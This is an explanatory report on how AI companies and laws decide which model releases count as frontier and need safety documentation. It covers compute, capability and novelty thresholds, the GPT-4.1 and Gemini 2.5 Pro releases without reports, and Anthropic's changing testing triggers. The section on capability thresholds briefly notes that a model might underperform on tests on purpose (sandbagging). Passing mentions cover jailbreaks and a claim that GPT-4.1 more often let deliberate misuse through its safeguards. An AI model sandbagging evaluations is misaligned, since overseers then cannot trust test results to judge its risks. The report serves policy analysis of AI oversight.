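# Which AI releases count as frontier, and which must come with safety documentation

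## Frontier models, safety documents and three kinds of threshold

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often publish a safety report when they release a new model, the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. The report describes how the company tested the model for dangerous abilities and what it did about any it found. Company policies, and more recently some laws, call for these reports only for "frontier" models, roughly the most capable of their day. Whether a new model needs a report therefore depends on whose definition of "frontier" applies and whether the model meets it.

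There is no agreed definition of a frontier model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, includes any general-purpose model or system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computation that went into training instead.

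### The documents and who reads them

The document that comes with a release is usually a system card, which some companies call a model card. It reports the safety tests and safeguards for that one model. The company largely decides what goes into it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. Even leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive sections on safety testing, while Meta's card for Llama 4 covered the model's environmental footprint alongside safeguards and critical risks.

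A safety framework is a company's standing policy on severe risks and is not written for any single release. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), all such frameworks set in advance the thresholds at which a model's risks call for closer inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. A system card can then report where a particular model stood relative to those thresholds.

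California's SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, as that law defines it. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires every such developer to provide basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. A developer may include all of this in its system card instead of writing a separate report.

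Brundage and colleagues say that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need to know whether a company's promised safeguards exist. They doubt that published documents can establish this, because many of the details are confidential and take an expert to interpret, and because the company is in effect assessing itself. But most outside assessment still relies on public information. If a company releases a model without a report, outsiders have to start from what they can learn by using it.

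### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). People easily confuse it with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

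Many developers do not publish the figure for their models, so outsiders estimate it. For language models the common formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments of the training text, counted again each time the model goes over them. *Estimation*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, explains the six in the formula. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds four. Some models use only part of their parameters on any one token (a design called mixture of experts), so only the active parameters go into the formula.

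Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That much training compute would take half a million A100 chips about a week at full capacity. It is almost ten times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 4% below California's threshold of 10^26. Training the model on another 1.7 trillion tokens would put it over California's threshold.

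Post-training could also push the example over 10^26. This is the training that follows the first large run on text, and it includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as the first run, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Adding 1% keeps the example under 10^26, but adding 14% brings it to about 1.09 × 10^26. They advised regulators to count only the first run, since developers fine-tune a model many times and would have to measure the compute again each time. California counts the later training as well. Whether a model this close to the threshold exceeds it depends on the counting rule, and an outsider who has to guess the number of tokens cannot realistically tell which side it is on.

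### Compute, capability and novelty thresholds

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded SB 53, defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. A compute threshold is based on training compute, and a capability threshold is based on what the model can do, for instance whether it could help a non-expert make a biological weapon.

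A novelty threshold is instead based on how far a model differs from an earlier one. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how companies change their safety frameworks, records that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once had a rule of this type. The rule treated a model as notably more performant, and so due for a full assessment, if it had four times the "effective compute" of an earlier model. Effective compute includes gains from better methods as well as from more arithmetic, so a fourfold increase means that the old methods would have needed four times the compute to perform as well. Anthropic later moved to risk reports at regular intervals.

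Any of these rules can burden a harmless model (what Brundage and colleagues call a false positive) or let a dangerous one through with too little scrutiny (a false negative).

Compute thresholds can catch models that aren't dangerous and miss ones that are, because they don't measure what a model does. Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that a model serving many languages needs extra compute for each one. The extra languages don't make it more useful as a weapon. Specialised models in biology and chemistry, on the other hand, can need so little compute that no practical threshold would catch them. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

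Capability thresholds measure danger more directly, but they depend on tests that are hard to do well. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in wording can greatly change a model's answers, that tests cannot easily prove an ability is absent, and that a company can pick the tests that suit it. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Most of these problems lead to false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability. False positives happen too, because the harm a capable model can do also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

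The effect of a novelty threshold depends heavily on which earlier model a new one is compared with. Suppose each of a company's releases has three times the effective compute of the last. If the company compares each model only with its immediate predecessor, no release reaches a fourfold trigger, even though the model two releases after the starting one has nine times its effective compute. Comparing each model with the last one that had a full assessment would solve this problem. A novelty threshold can also require a full assessment of a model that has improved a great deal but is still too weak to do much damage.

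Developers can also estimate training compute before training begins, whereas they get test results only once there is a model to test, which is too late for a duty about how to train it. Who applies the rule matters as well. The California report describes an earlier AI policy in New York that left companies to decide whether it covered them, and many concluded it did not. Outsiders can rerun a capability test if they have access to the model, but to check training compute they need someone who can see the computers, such as the cloud provider that rents them out.

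### The 2023 commitments and the executive order

The first widely adopted promise to publish safety reports defined its scope relative to existing models, without a numerical threshold. In July 2023 several AI companies agreed to the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). One commitment was to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope, covering the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations and the results of adversarial testing. The scope included only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the document named GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as that frontier.

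A second list, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), followed in September. It instead covered models more powerful overall than the most advanced model of the company making the promise. Under the July wording, a company somewhat behind its rivals could release one improved model after another without having to report on any of them. The September wording covers each of those models. Both leave out a smaller or cheaper model that is less powerful than one its maker has already released, whatever its risks. Neither list explains how to measure "overall more powerful" or what makes a release "significant", so in practice the company decides.

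The number 10^26 entered policy a few weeks later, in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), starts with a definition based on capability. A "dual-use foundation model" is a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model that meets this definition is still covered if it has safeguards.

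Nobody could apply that definition to a model that did not exist yet, so the order required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions. Until those were ready, reporting duties would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, the security of their models and the results of their adversarial tests, but the order did not require them to publish any of this.

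The order's general threshold was higher than the training compute of any model then known. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* puts it at roughly five times the training compute of GPT-4, and Heim and Koessler found that as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model that reached it. They interpret the threshold as a deliberate choice to watch for models beyond the existing frontier, where surprises are most likely, even though it might miss some risky models below it. The European Union's lower threshold covered models already on the market. Hooker objected that none of these policies gave a reason for its particular number, and the order indeed gives none. President Trump revoked the order on entering office in January 2025. By then, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that used the order's threshold. SB 53 used it again in 2025.

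### The 2024 argument over compute

Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for compute thresholds in 2024. Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, the error with its capabilities, and the capabilities with risk. Each of these correlations is imperfect, so they called compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They still favored it because a developer can estimate it before training and knows it before release, calculating it costs almost nothing, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. Developers also cannot easily cut compute to escape a rule without weakening the model. And because compute is expensive (by their estimate about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26), a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

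They concluded from this that compute should serve as an initial filter. Cruder measures should trigger lighter, more provisional duties. Crossing the compute threshold should lead to a notification and a proper evaluation, and the evaluation should then determine which safeguards the model needs. They considered replacing compute with effective compute but advised regulators against it for the time being because there was no standard way to measure it.

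Hooker thought the first correlation too unstable to rely on, because several small models had beaten much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Better data and training methods explained much of this, as did techniques that use compute after training, when the model is answering a question. These techniques could improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, but a training threshold does not count them. She proposed a threshold that changes each year with the models released, and an index of several measures in place of compute alone.

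The leaderboard evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares parameters, and by the formula above, a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests. But both sides agreed that a given amount of compute produces more capable models every year. They disagreed mainly about how fast this would happen. Heim and Koessler argued that the change would be gradual, so regulators could adjust the threshold along the way.

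Events have favoured Hooker on that question. The California report concluded in 2025 that compute thresholds should not stand alone and would work best, if used at all, as a first screen. *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, likewise treats compute as a stand-in until better measures mature. By January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were citing initial training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, since reinforcement learning and the compute used to answer queries had both grown in relative importance. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing compute thresholds and found that none imposes any duty based on compute used after training. It suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times.

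## GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, released without a safety report

In the spring of 2025, no law required AI companies to publish a safety report with a new model. The leading companies had promised governments that they would publish such reports, but they decided for themselves which releases the promises covered. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25 without a model card, explained that the release was only experimental, and published the card three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14 and said it would not write a system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

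### GPT-4.1

GPT-4.1 came in three sizes. At first only software developers could use it, through OpenAI's API (the interface that lets other programs send requests to a model). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* advertised major gains in coding and in following instructions over GPT-4o, an earlier general-purpose model. GPT-4.1 could take in up to a million tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o. The table gives some of OpenAI's own scores, in percent. The last two columns show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

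| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 54.6 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| Aider polyglot, diff format (editing code) | 52.9 | 18.2 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 60.4 |
| MultiChallenge (following instructions) | 38.3 | 27.8 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 39.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 66.3 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |

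GPT-4.1 beat every other OpenAI model in the comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, but the reasoning models stayed well ahead in science and mathematics. OpenAI left out Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reportedly scored 70% on SWE-bench, according to The Decoder. GPT-4.1 therefore did not lead the industry in coding, a commercially important skill.

In TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", so it would get no separate system card. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that system cards were voluntary and that companies could decide whether and when to publish them. But he also called them the industry's main tool for transparency, and before the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, OpenAI itself had described them as "a key part" of its approach to accountability. Thomas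 Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, thought GPT-4.1's improved performance made a report more necessary, since a more sophisticated model can pose a higher risk.

OpenAI defended the decision at more length on May 14, when it brought GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT subscribers. According to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, the company's head of safety systems argued that the model "doesn't introduce new modalities or ways of interacting with the model" (modalities are types of input or output, such as images or sound). *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI also argued that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI had not yet released either model when it first released GPT-4.1.

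These arguments are about what GPT-4.1 could do and how people would use it. A system card also reports how well a model's safeguards work, and a less capable model can easily have worse safeguards than a more capable one. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, had compared GPT-4.1 with its predecessor and found it three times as likely to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. A single test by a company that sells such testing is weak evidence, but OpenAI had published no system card with figures to compare.

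On the day GPT-4.1 launched in ChatGPT, OpenAI opened a web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub. *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* (Wiggers, 2025) reports that the page shows how OpenAI's models score on tests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) and hallucinations. GPT-4.1 was among the models listed. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* quotes OpenAI describing the contents as "a subset" of its safety results. The hub partly filled the gap on safeguards, a month late, but the tests that Wiggers lists do not cover help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, which are the main concern of OpenAI's safety framework.

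### What OpenAI's framework covered

The second version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated April 15, 2025, one day after GPT-4.1's release, and OpenAI described o3 and o4-mini as the first launch under it. GPT-4.1 therefore came out under the earlier version, published in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). But OpenAI was still calling GPT-4.1 "not frontier" a month after adopting the new version, so it is fair to compare that claim with the new wording.

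The framework covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing report on safeguards does not already address. The thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. This combines a capability threshold with a novelty threshold and makes no use of training compute. OpenAI gives four examples of what is covered:

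- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company, such as o1 or o3;
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks on its own) that substantially advances the frontier of capability;
- any change in how it deploys an existing model, such as a significant new feature, that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable;
- incremental updates and distilled models (typically smaller models trained on a larger one's output) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

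The framework does not define "frontier model", and OpenAI used the term inconsistently. When OpenAI announced the new version, it promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model release, and it listed GPT-4.5 among the releases for which it had already done so. But GPT-4.5 scored below o1, an older model, on every test in the table above. If a model stops being frontier because a reasoning model outperforms it, GPT-4.5 did not qualify either. GPT-4.1 had no system card, although it beat GPT-4.5 on three of the five tests. OpenAI planned to switch off GPT-4.5, which had a system card, in the API that July because GPT-4.1 was similar or better in many respects and much cheaper.

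Size might explain the difference, although OpenAI didn't give that reason and the framework doesn't define frontier by training compute. OpenAI (2025) introduced GPT-4.5 in its system card as its "largest and most knowledgeable model yet", which would fit a compute-based definition. GPT-4.1 would probably have counted as frontier under the Frontier Model Forum's twelve-month definition, since OpenAI said it beat GPT-4o across the board, and even GPT-4o was less than a year old.

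The example about incremental updates looks like the closest fit. GPT-4.1 completed 21 percentage points more of the SWE-bench tasks than GPT-4o, a significant increase by any ordinary standard. However, the increase also has to be unexpected. OpenAI had trained the model with coding in mind and could say that it expected the improvement. Outsiders cannot check this, because only the company knows what it expected. The condition is also strange, because expecting a large improvement does not make it safer.

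OpenAI's best argument comes from the general rule. It tested o3 and o4-mini before their release, and neither reached the lower of its two danger levels in any category. If those models were stronger than GPT-4.1 in the relevant areas, GPT-4.1 had little chance of reaching that level. OpenAI may well have run the tests on GPT-4.1 too and found nothing alarming. It could have said so in a short report, but the framework does not clearly require one. In the framework, OpenAI promises to publish results "for major deployments", another term it does not define, and leaves ambiguous cases about coverage to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders.

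The decision not to publish a report therefore looks defensible under the framework, although "not a frontier model" is a poor summary of why. No public evidence shows that OpenAI designed GPT-4.1 or its release to avoid a report, and it didn't need to, because the framework's wording let OpenAI decide whether to publish one.

The scope clause seems to have stayed the same since. On August 18, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version as the framework in use.

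On May 28, 2026, OpenAI added a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its new legal duties. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The new framework covers frontier models as California defines them and systemic-risk models as the EU defines them, and it commits OpenAI to reporting on the risk assessment of each. A model could now need a report because of its training compute even if OpenAI doesn't consider it a frontier model. OpenAI has also changed its habits, for example by giving GPT-5.5 Instant its own system card although GPT-5.5 already had one.

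### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google could hardly have claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not a frontier model. Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google presented the model as its most capable yet and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google had labelled the release "Experimental", but anyone could use it for free from March 25.

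Most of the dates here come from *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. On April 2 a Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro internally before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". The next day Google's head of product for Gemini said the company had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental".

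Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on April 16, 22 days after the public got access to an experimental version. The six-page card described a "Preview" version, which PauseAI considers essentially the same model. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the card's information on safety evaluations "meager", according to Fortune. Google told the magazine that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report once the final version was ready. The card did not mention outside testing until April 28, when Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming any. A longer report in June did not name them either.

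Labeling a release experimental does not change the risk of misuse, which depends on who can use the model and what it can do for them. There is a reasonable case for documenting such a release lightly, because the company may still be changing the model and a careful report could be out of date within weeks. But if the preview was essentially the same model, Google had no different model to document three weeks later. By its own account, Google had also finished its pre-release tests, so it could have published at least those results on March 25.

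The "experimental" label can permanently exempt a model from needing a model card, because the company may replace the model before declaring it finished. According to a footnote in the index of cards on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, Gemini 2.0 Pro "was released as an experimental model only".

### The Seoul commitments

On August 29, 2025, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and other companies had signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The commitments are voluntary, and no country enforces them. Nolan reported that the parliamentarians called the late model card a "failure to honour" the commitments and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also objected that the card lacked detail and that Google refused to confirm whether government bodies had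 tested the model.

Three of the commitments are relevant to the complaint. Companies agreed to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". They agreed to "provide public transparency" about how they carry out their commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks. None of the three mentions a model card or sets a deadline.

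The complaint about lateness is weaker than the letter suggests. Google said it had assessed the model before release, and the commitment on assessment does not require it to publish the results on the day of release. PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of that commitment.

The complaint about outside testers is stronger. The words "if at all" mean that a company can meet this commitment by saying that no outsiders took part. Google neither said that nor gave any details, even when Nolan and Kahn asked directly whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model. After the letter appeared, Google told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, checks its models and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". It also said that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on March 25. The institute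 therefore could not have found a problem in time to delay the launch, and the public did not learn this until five months later.

Google had also made two earlier promises. One was the G7's voluntary code of conduct of October 2023, under which companies publicly report the capabilities and limitations of advanced systems. The other was the July 2023 White House commitment to report on models beyond the industry frontier. Nolan and Kahn took "frontier" to mean the frontier at the time of each release and judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly in scope. On the same reading, GPT-4.1 was probably out of scope, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already better at GPT-4.1's strongest skill. But if the standard stays fixed at the models the commitment named in 2023, GPT-4.1 exceeds it and OpenAI owed a report.

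### Not frontier, or not yet released

Other safety reports also came late that year. In February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes up what it finds, and published the system card weeks later, as Nolan and Kahn reported. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August. Both companies eventually documented these systems, but the delays still matter because people were using the systems before anyone outside could read how the developer had tested them.

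A safety report can also appear on time but cover the wrong version of a model. In December 2024, OpenAI drew criticism for a safety report with benchmark results from a different version than the one it had put into production, according to TechCrunch. Checking only whether a report exists would miss this.

TechCrunch concluded in April 2025 that leading developers appeared to have lowered their reporting standards. The examples support the suspicion, but journalists picked them because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often safety documents are late or missing. Measuring that would require a list of all major releases, with the date each model became publicly available and the date of its first safety document. *AI Transparency Atlas* cannot be used to estimate the rate either, because it samples model cards and therefore leaves out any model that never got one.

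OpenAI and Google gave different reasons for not publishing a safety report on release day, and each reason calls for a different fix. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 ranked too low to need a system card, however many people used it. If that argument holds, OpenAI never has to publish one. Preventing this would mean either defining "frontier" by something other than the developer's own ranking of its models or requiring at least a short report for every major release. Google accepted that it owed a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and disputed only when it was due. The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible and to commit to a timetable for its reports.

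The parliamentarians' definition of deployment would have made Google's card due on March 25. It would not have changed the case of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had plainly deployed. California's later law, SB 53, similarly counts a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it.

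## When labs' own rules treat an update as a new model

AI companies release updated models every few months, often changing only a decimal in the name. Repeating every safety test on each update would take a lot of work, and the results would often match the previous model's. Companies therefore need a novelty threshold to decide which updates require new tests or a new report. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules have their own criteria for modified models. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its fourfold rule with a schedule and its own judgment.

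### The "notably more capable" test

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. A model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, split the testing into two stages. A preliminary assessment established whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. Either of two changes was enough:

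- a rise of at least four times in effective compute, judged by automated tests in areas relevant to the risks;
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of getting more out of a model.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. Otherwise, under the policy, "no further testing is necessary".

A comprehensive assessment took much more work. Anthropic had to identify the most likely ways someone could misuse the model and test it for the skills that misuse would require. It tested versions without safety training, because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is. It also had to allow for the tools and prompting skills of a realistic attacker, and forecast how the results might change before the next round of testing. If Anthropic could not show that the model was safely below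 a capability threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

Whether a model got a system card did not depend on the test. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) separately promised model cards for "significant new models", and version 2.2 still listed model cards among the basic measures for any deployment. A minor update could therefore have a card without a comprehensive assessment.

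A company cannot read effective compute off its computers and has to estimate it. If the earlier model used C₀ operations in training, and the same methods would have needed C* to match the new model, the rise is:

K = C* ÷ C₀

Suppose the earlier model was trained with 10^25 FLOP. The new model is trained with twice as much, using improved methods that need only half the compute for the same result. It performs as well as the old methods would have at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so K is 4. The new model therefore needs a comprehensive assessment, even though its training compute has only doubled.

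Anthropic defined effective compute for the pretrained model, before any post-training. But fine-tuning, better prompts and tool-use software can all make a model more capable without another large training run. Anthropic had no good way to measure these gains, so it used elapsed time as a proxy. This is crude, since a company can do a little or a lot of post-training in six months.

### Three releases, two baselines

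Which earlier model a release is compared with can matter more than the fourfold threshold. If a company's releases each have three times the effective compute of the last, the third release after a full assessment has 27 times the effective compute of the assessed model, but only three times that of the release before it.

| Model | Effective compute | Rise since previous release | Rise since last full assessment |
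|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (fully assessed) | 1 | | |
| First release | 3 | 3× | 3× |
| Second release | 9 | 3× | 9× (needs a full assessment) |
| Third release | 27 | 3× | 3× |

If the company compares each model only with the previous release, the third release has 27 times the effective compute of the last model that received a comprehensive assessment, and the gap keeps growing. Under version 2.2, the baseline was the last comprehensively assessed model, so the second release would have needed an assessment. That release would then have become the new baseline, and the third would not have needed one.

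The fourfold threshold in Anthropic's original policy also depended on another number. The policy called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a dangerous level of capability. A later model could skip the full assessment only if it had less than four times the effective compute of one that had passed, so the buffer covered it with some room for error. Anthropic did not keep the buffer for long.

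### From three months to six

The first version of the policy used three months of post-training as its second trigger. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page. Its most recent evaluations finished three days late. Some evaluations omitted basic ways to get the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

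Version 2.0, published the same day, extended the testing interval from three months to six and kept the fourfold trigger. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness. The missing techniques support that explanation, since a rushed test that underestimates a model is worse than a careful one a few weeks later. But the three-day delay was trivial, and alone would be a poor reason to double the interval.

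The new version also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts, because Anthropic did not think the science of evaluation could support a precise figure. This was probably a more accurate reflection of what the tests could show, but it removed the margin that had justified the fourfold interval. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 did not change the trigger.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the limits of outside checking

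In 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said that it did not reach the fourfold trigger. The model solved 64% of the problems on one of the company's internal coding tests, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. In an online discussion of the release, one commenter thought the trigger might be too high if a model could nearly double an earlier model's score on such a relevant test without reaching it. The commenter suggested that Anthropic publish predictions and reconsider the trigger if a model beat them by 10% or more.

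The suggestion is reasonable, but the two scores aren't enough to tell whether Anthropic applied its rule correctly. Going from 38% to 64% might take twice the effective compute or ten times as much, depending on how steeply scores on that test rise with compute. Only someone who had trained a series of models and tested them all would know how steep that rise is.

Another commenter raised a deeper problem. For a given amount of training compute, a model performs best with roughly 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Companies often train a smaller model on much more text than that, because smaller models are cheaper to run. The commenter's example had three models, with N standing for the number of parameters in the first:

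| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | N | 20N | 120N² | |
| B | N/3 | 180N | 360N² | about the same as A |
| C | 3N | 60N | 1,080N² | much better than A or B |

Model B uses three times as much compute as Model A but performs about as well. Model C uses three times as much as Model B, and all of the improvement from A to C comes between B and C.

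One way to calculate effective compute is to multiply training compute by a factor for better methods. All three models here use the same methods, so B has three times the effective compute of A, and C has three times that of B. The other way is to go by performance, which makes B equal to A and C nine times either of them. Comparing C only with B gives threefold by the first calculation and ninefold by the second, so only the second exceeds the fourfold trigger. Comparing C with A gives ninefold both ways, which is another reason to use the last full assessment as the baseline.

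The commenter guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a model like B because it was cheaper to use than Claude 3 Opus. If so, the first calculation would give it a higher figure than the second, but the commenters could not tell which calculation Anthropic had used. A third participant argued that "effective" should mean the second. Anthropic's definition in version 2.2 is indeed based on performance, although the company called the measurement "an open research question" and said it might switch to another metric.

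Even with a clear definition, outsiders would need the test data, the weight given to each part, and the score of the pretrained model, which users never see, to check the figure. They would also need the curve that relates the earlier model's performance to compute. The six-month trigger is much easier to check, because it requires only the date of the last comprehensive assessment.

### The policy in force in late 2026

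Version 3.0, from February 2026, rewrote the policy. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in effect since July 8, as the newest. Neither of the old triggers is part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A new model can now lead to three kinds of document:

| Document | When it is due | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| System card | With each new model | That model |
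| Risk Report | Every three to six months | All publicly deployed models, and some used only inside the company |
| Separate risk analysis | When Anthropic deploys a "significantly more capable" model | How that model changes earlier conclusions about risk |

The policy mentions the practice of publishing system cards mainly to contrast it with Risk Reports, which do not come with each release. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic described system cards as "published each time we release a model" and made no exception for small updates.

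A Risk Report is closer to the old comprehensive assessment. In it, Anthropic has to set out what its models can do, which safeguards it uses, how much risk remains and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It can analyze similar models together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, centers its argument about misaligned AI on Mythos 5 and a model it calls "Model 2", and covers the other models in about a page. The next report was due by February 2027.

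Each report covers the models deployed on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. A model released just after that date might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months. The separate analysis is supposed to prevent this delay for important releases. It also applies to models used only inside the company, if they could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or of automating research. For those, Anthropic has 30 days after reaching that conclusion.

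Anthropic decides what "significantly more capable" means, and the policy gives no number. Anthropic also now compares a new model with every model whose relevant risks it has already analyzed publicly, including in a system card. In the three-release example, a system card for the first release could make that release the new baseline. The second release would then be three times ahead of the baseline instead of nine, even though no one had done a full assessment in between.

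The regular Risk Reports limit how far this can go, but the limit depends on how fast models improve. In version 3.4, Anthropic gives ninefold annual growth in effective compute as an example of a normal pace of progress. At that pace a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so the old six-month trigger would usually have come first and the new schedule is at least as strict. At double that pace, which Anthropic treats as a warning sign, effective compute grows 81-fold a year, rising fourfold in less than four months and ninefold in six. The old rule would then have required a comprehensive assessment within four months, while the new one could allow six unless Anthropic judged the model significantly more capable.

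One advantage of the new policy is that outsiders can see whether a Risk Report appeared on time, whereas they had no way to check whether effective compute had risen fourfold.

### The case for lighter documents

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on how its members test their models, makes the companies' case most fully. It describes three levels of assessment. The lightest compares a new model with an earlier one, mostly on automated benchmarks, and takes days. The next tests for skills that experts think an attacker would need to cause serious harm, such as laboratory technique, and can take a couple of weeks. The heaviest simulates large parts of an attack, for example by giving novices a series of laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. The Forum calls these studies "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that running them on every model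 would be informative. It suggests running them periodically and applying the results to similar models.

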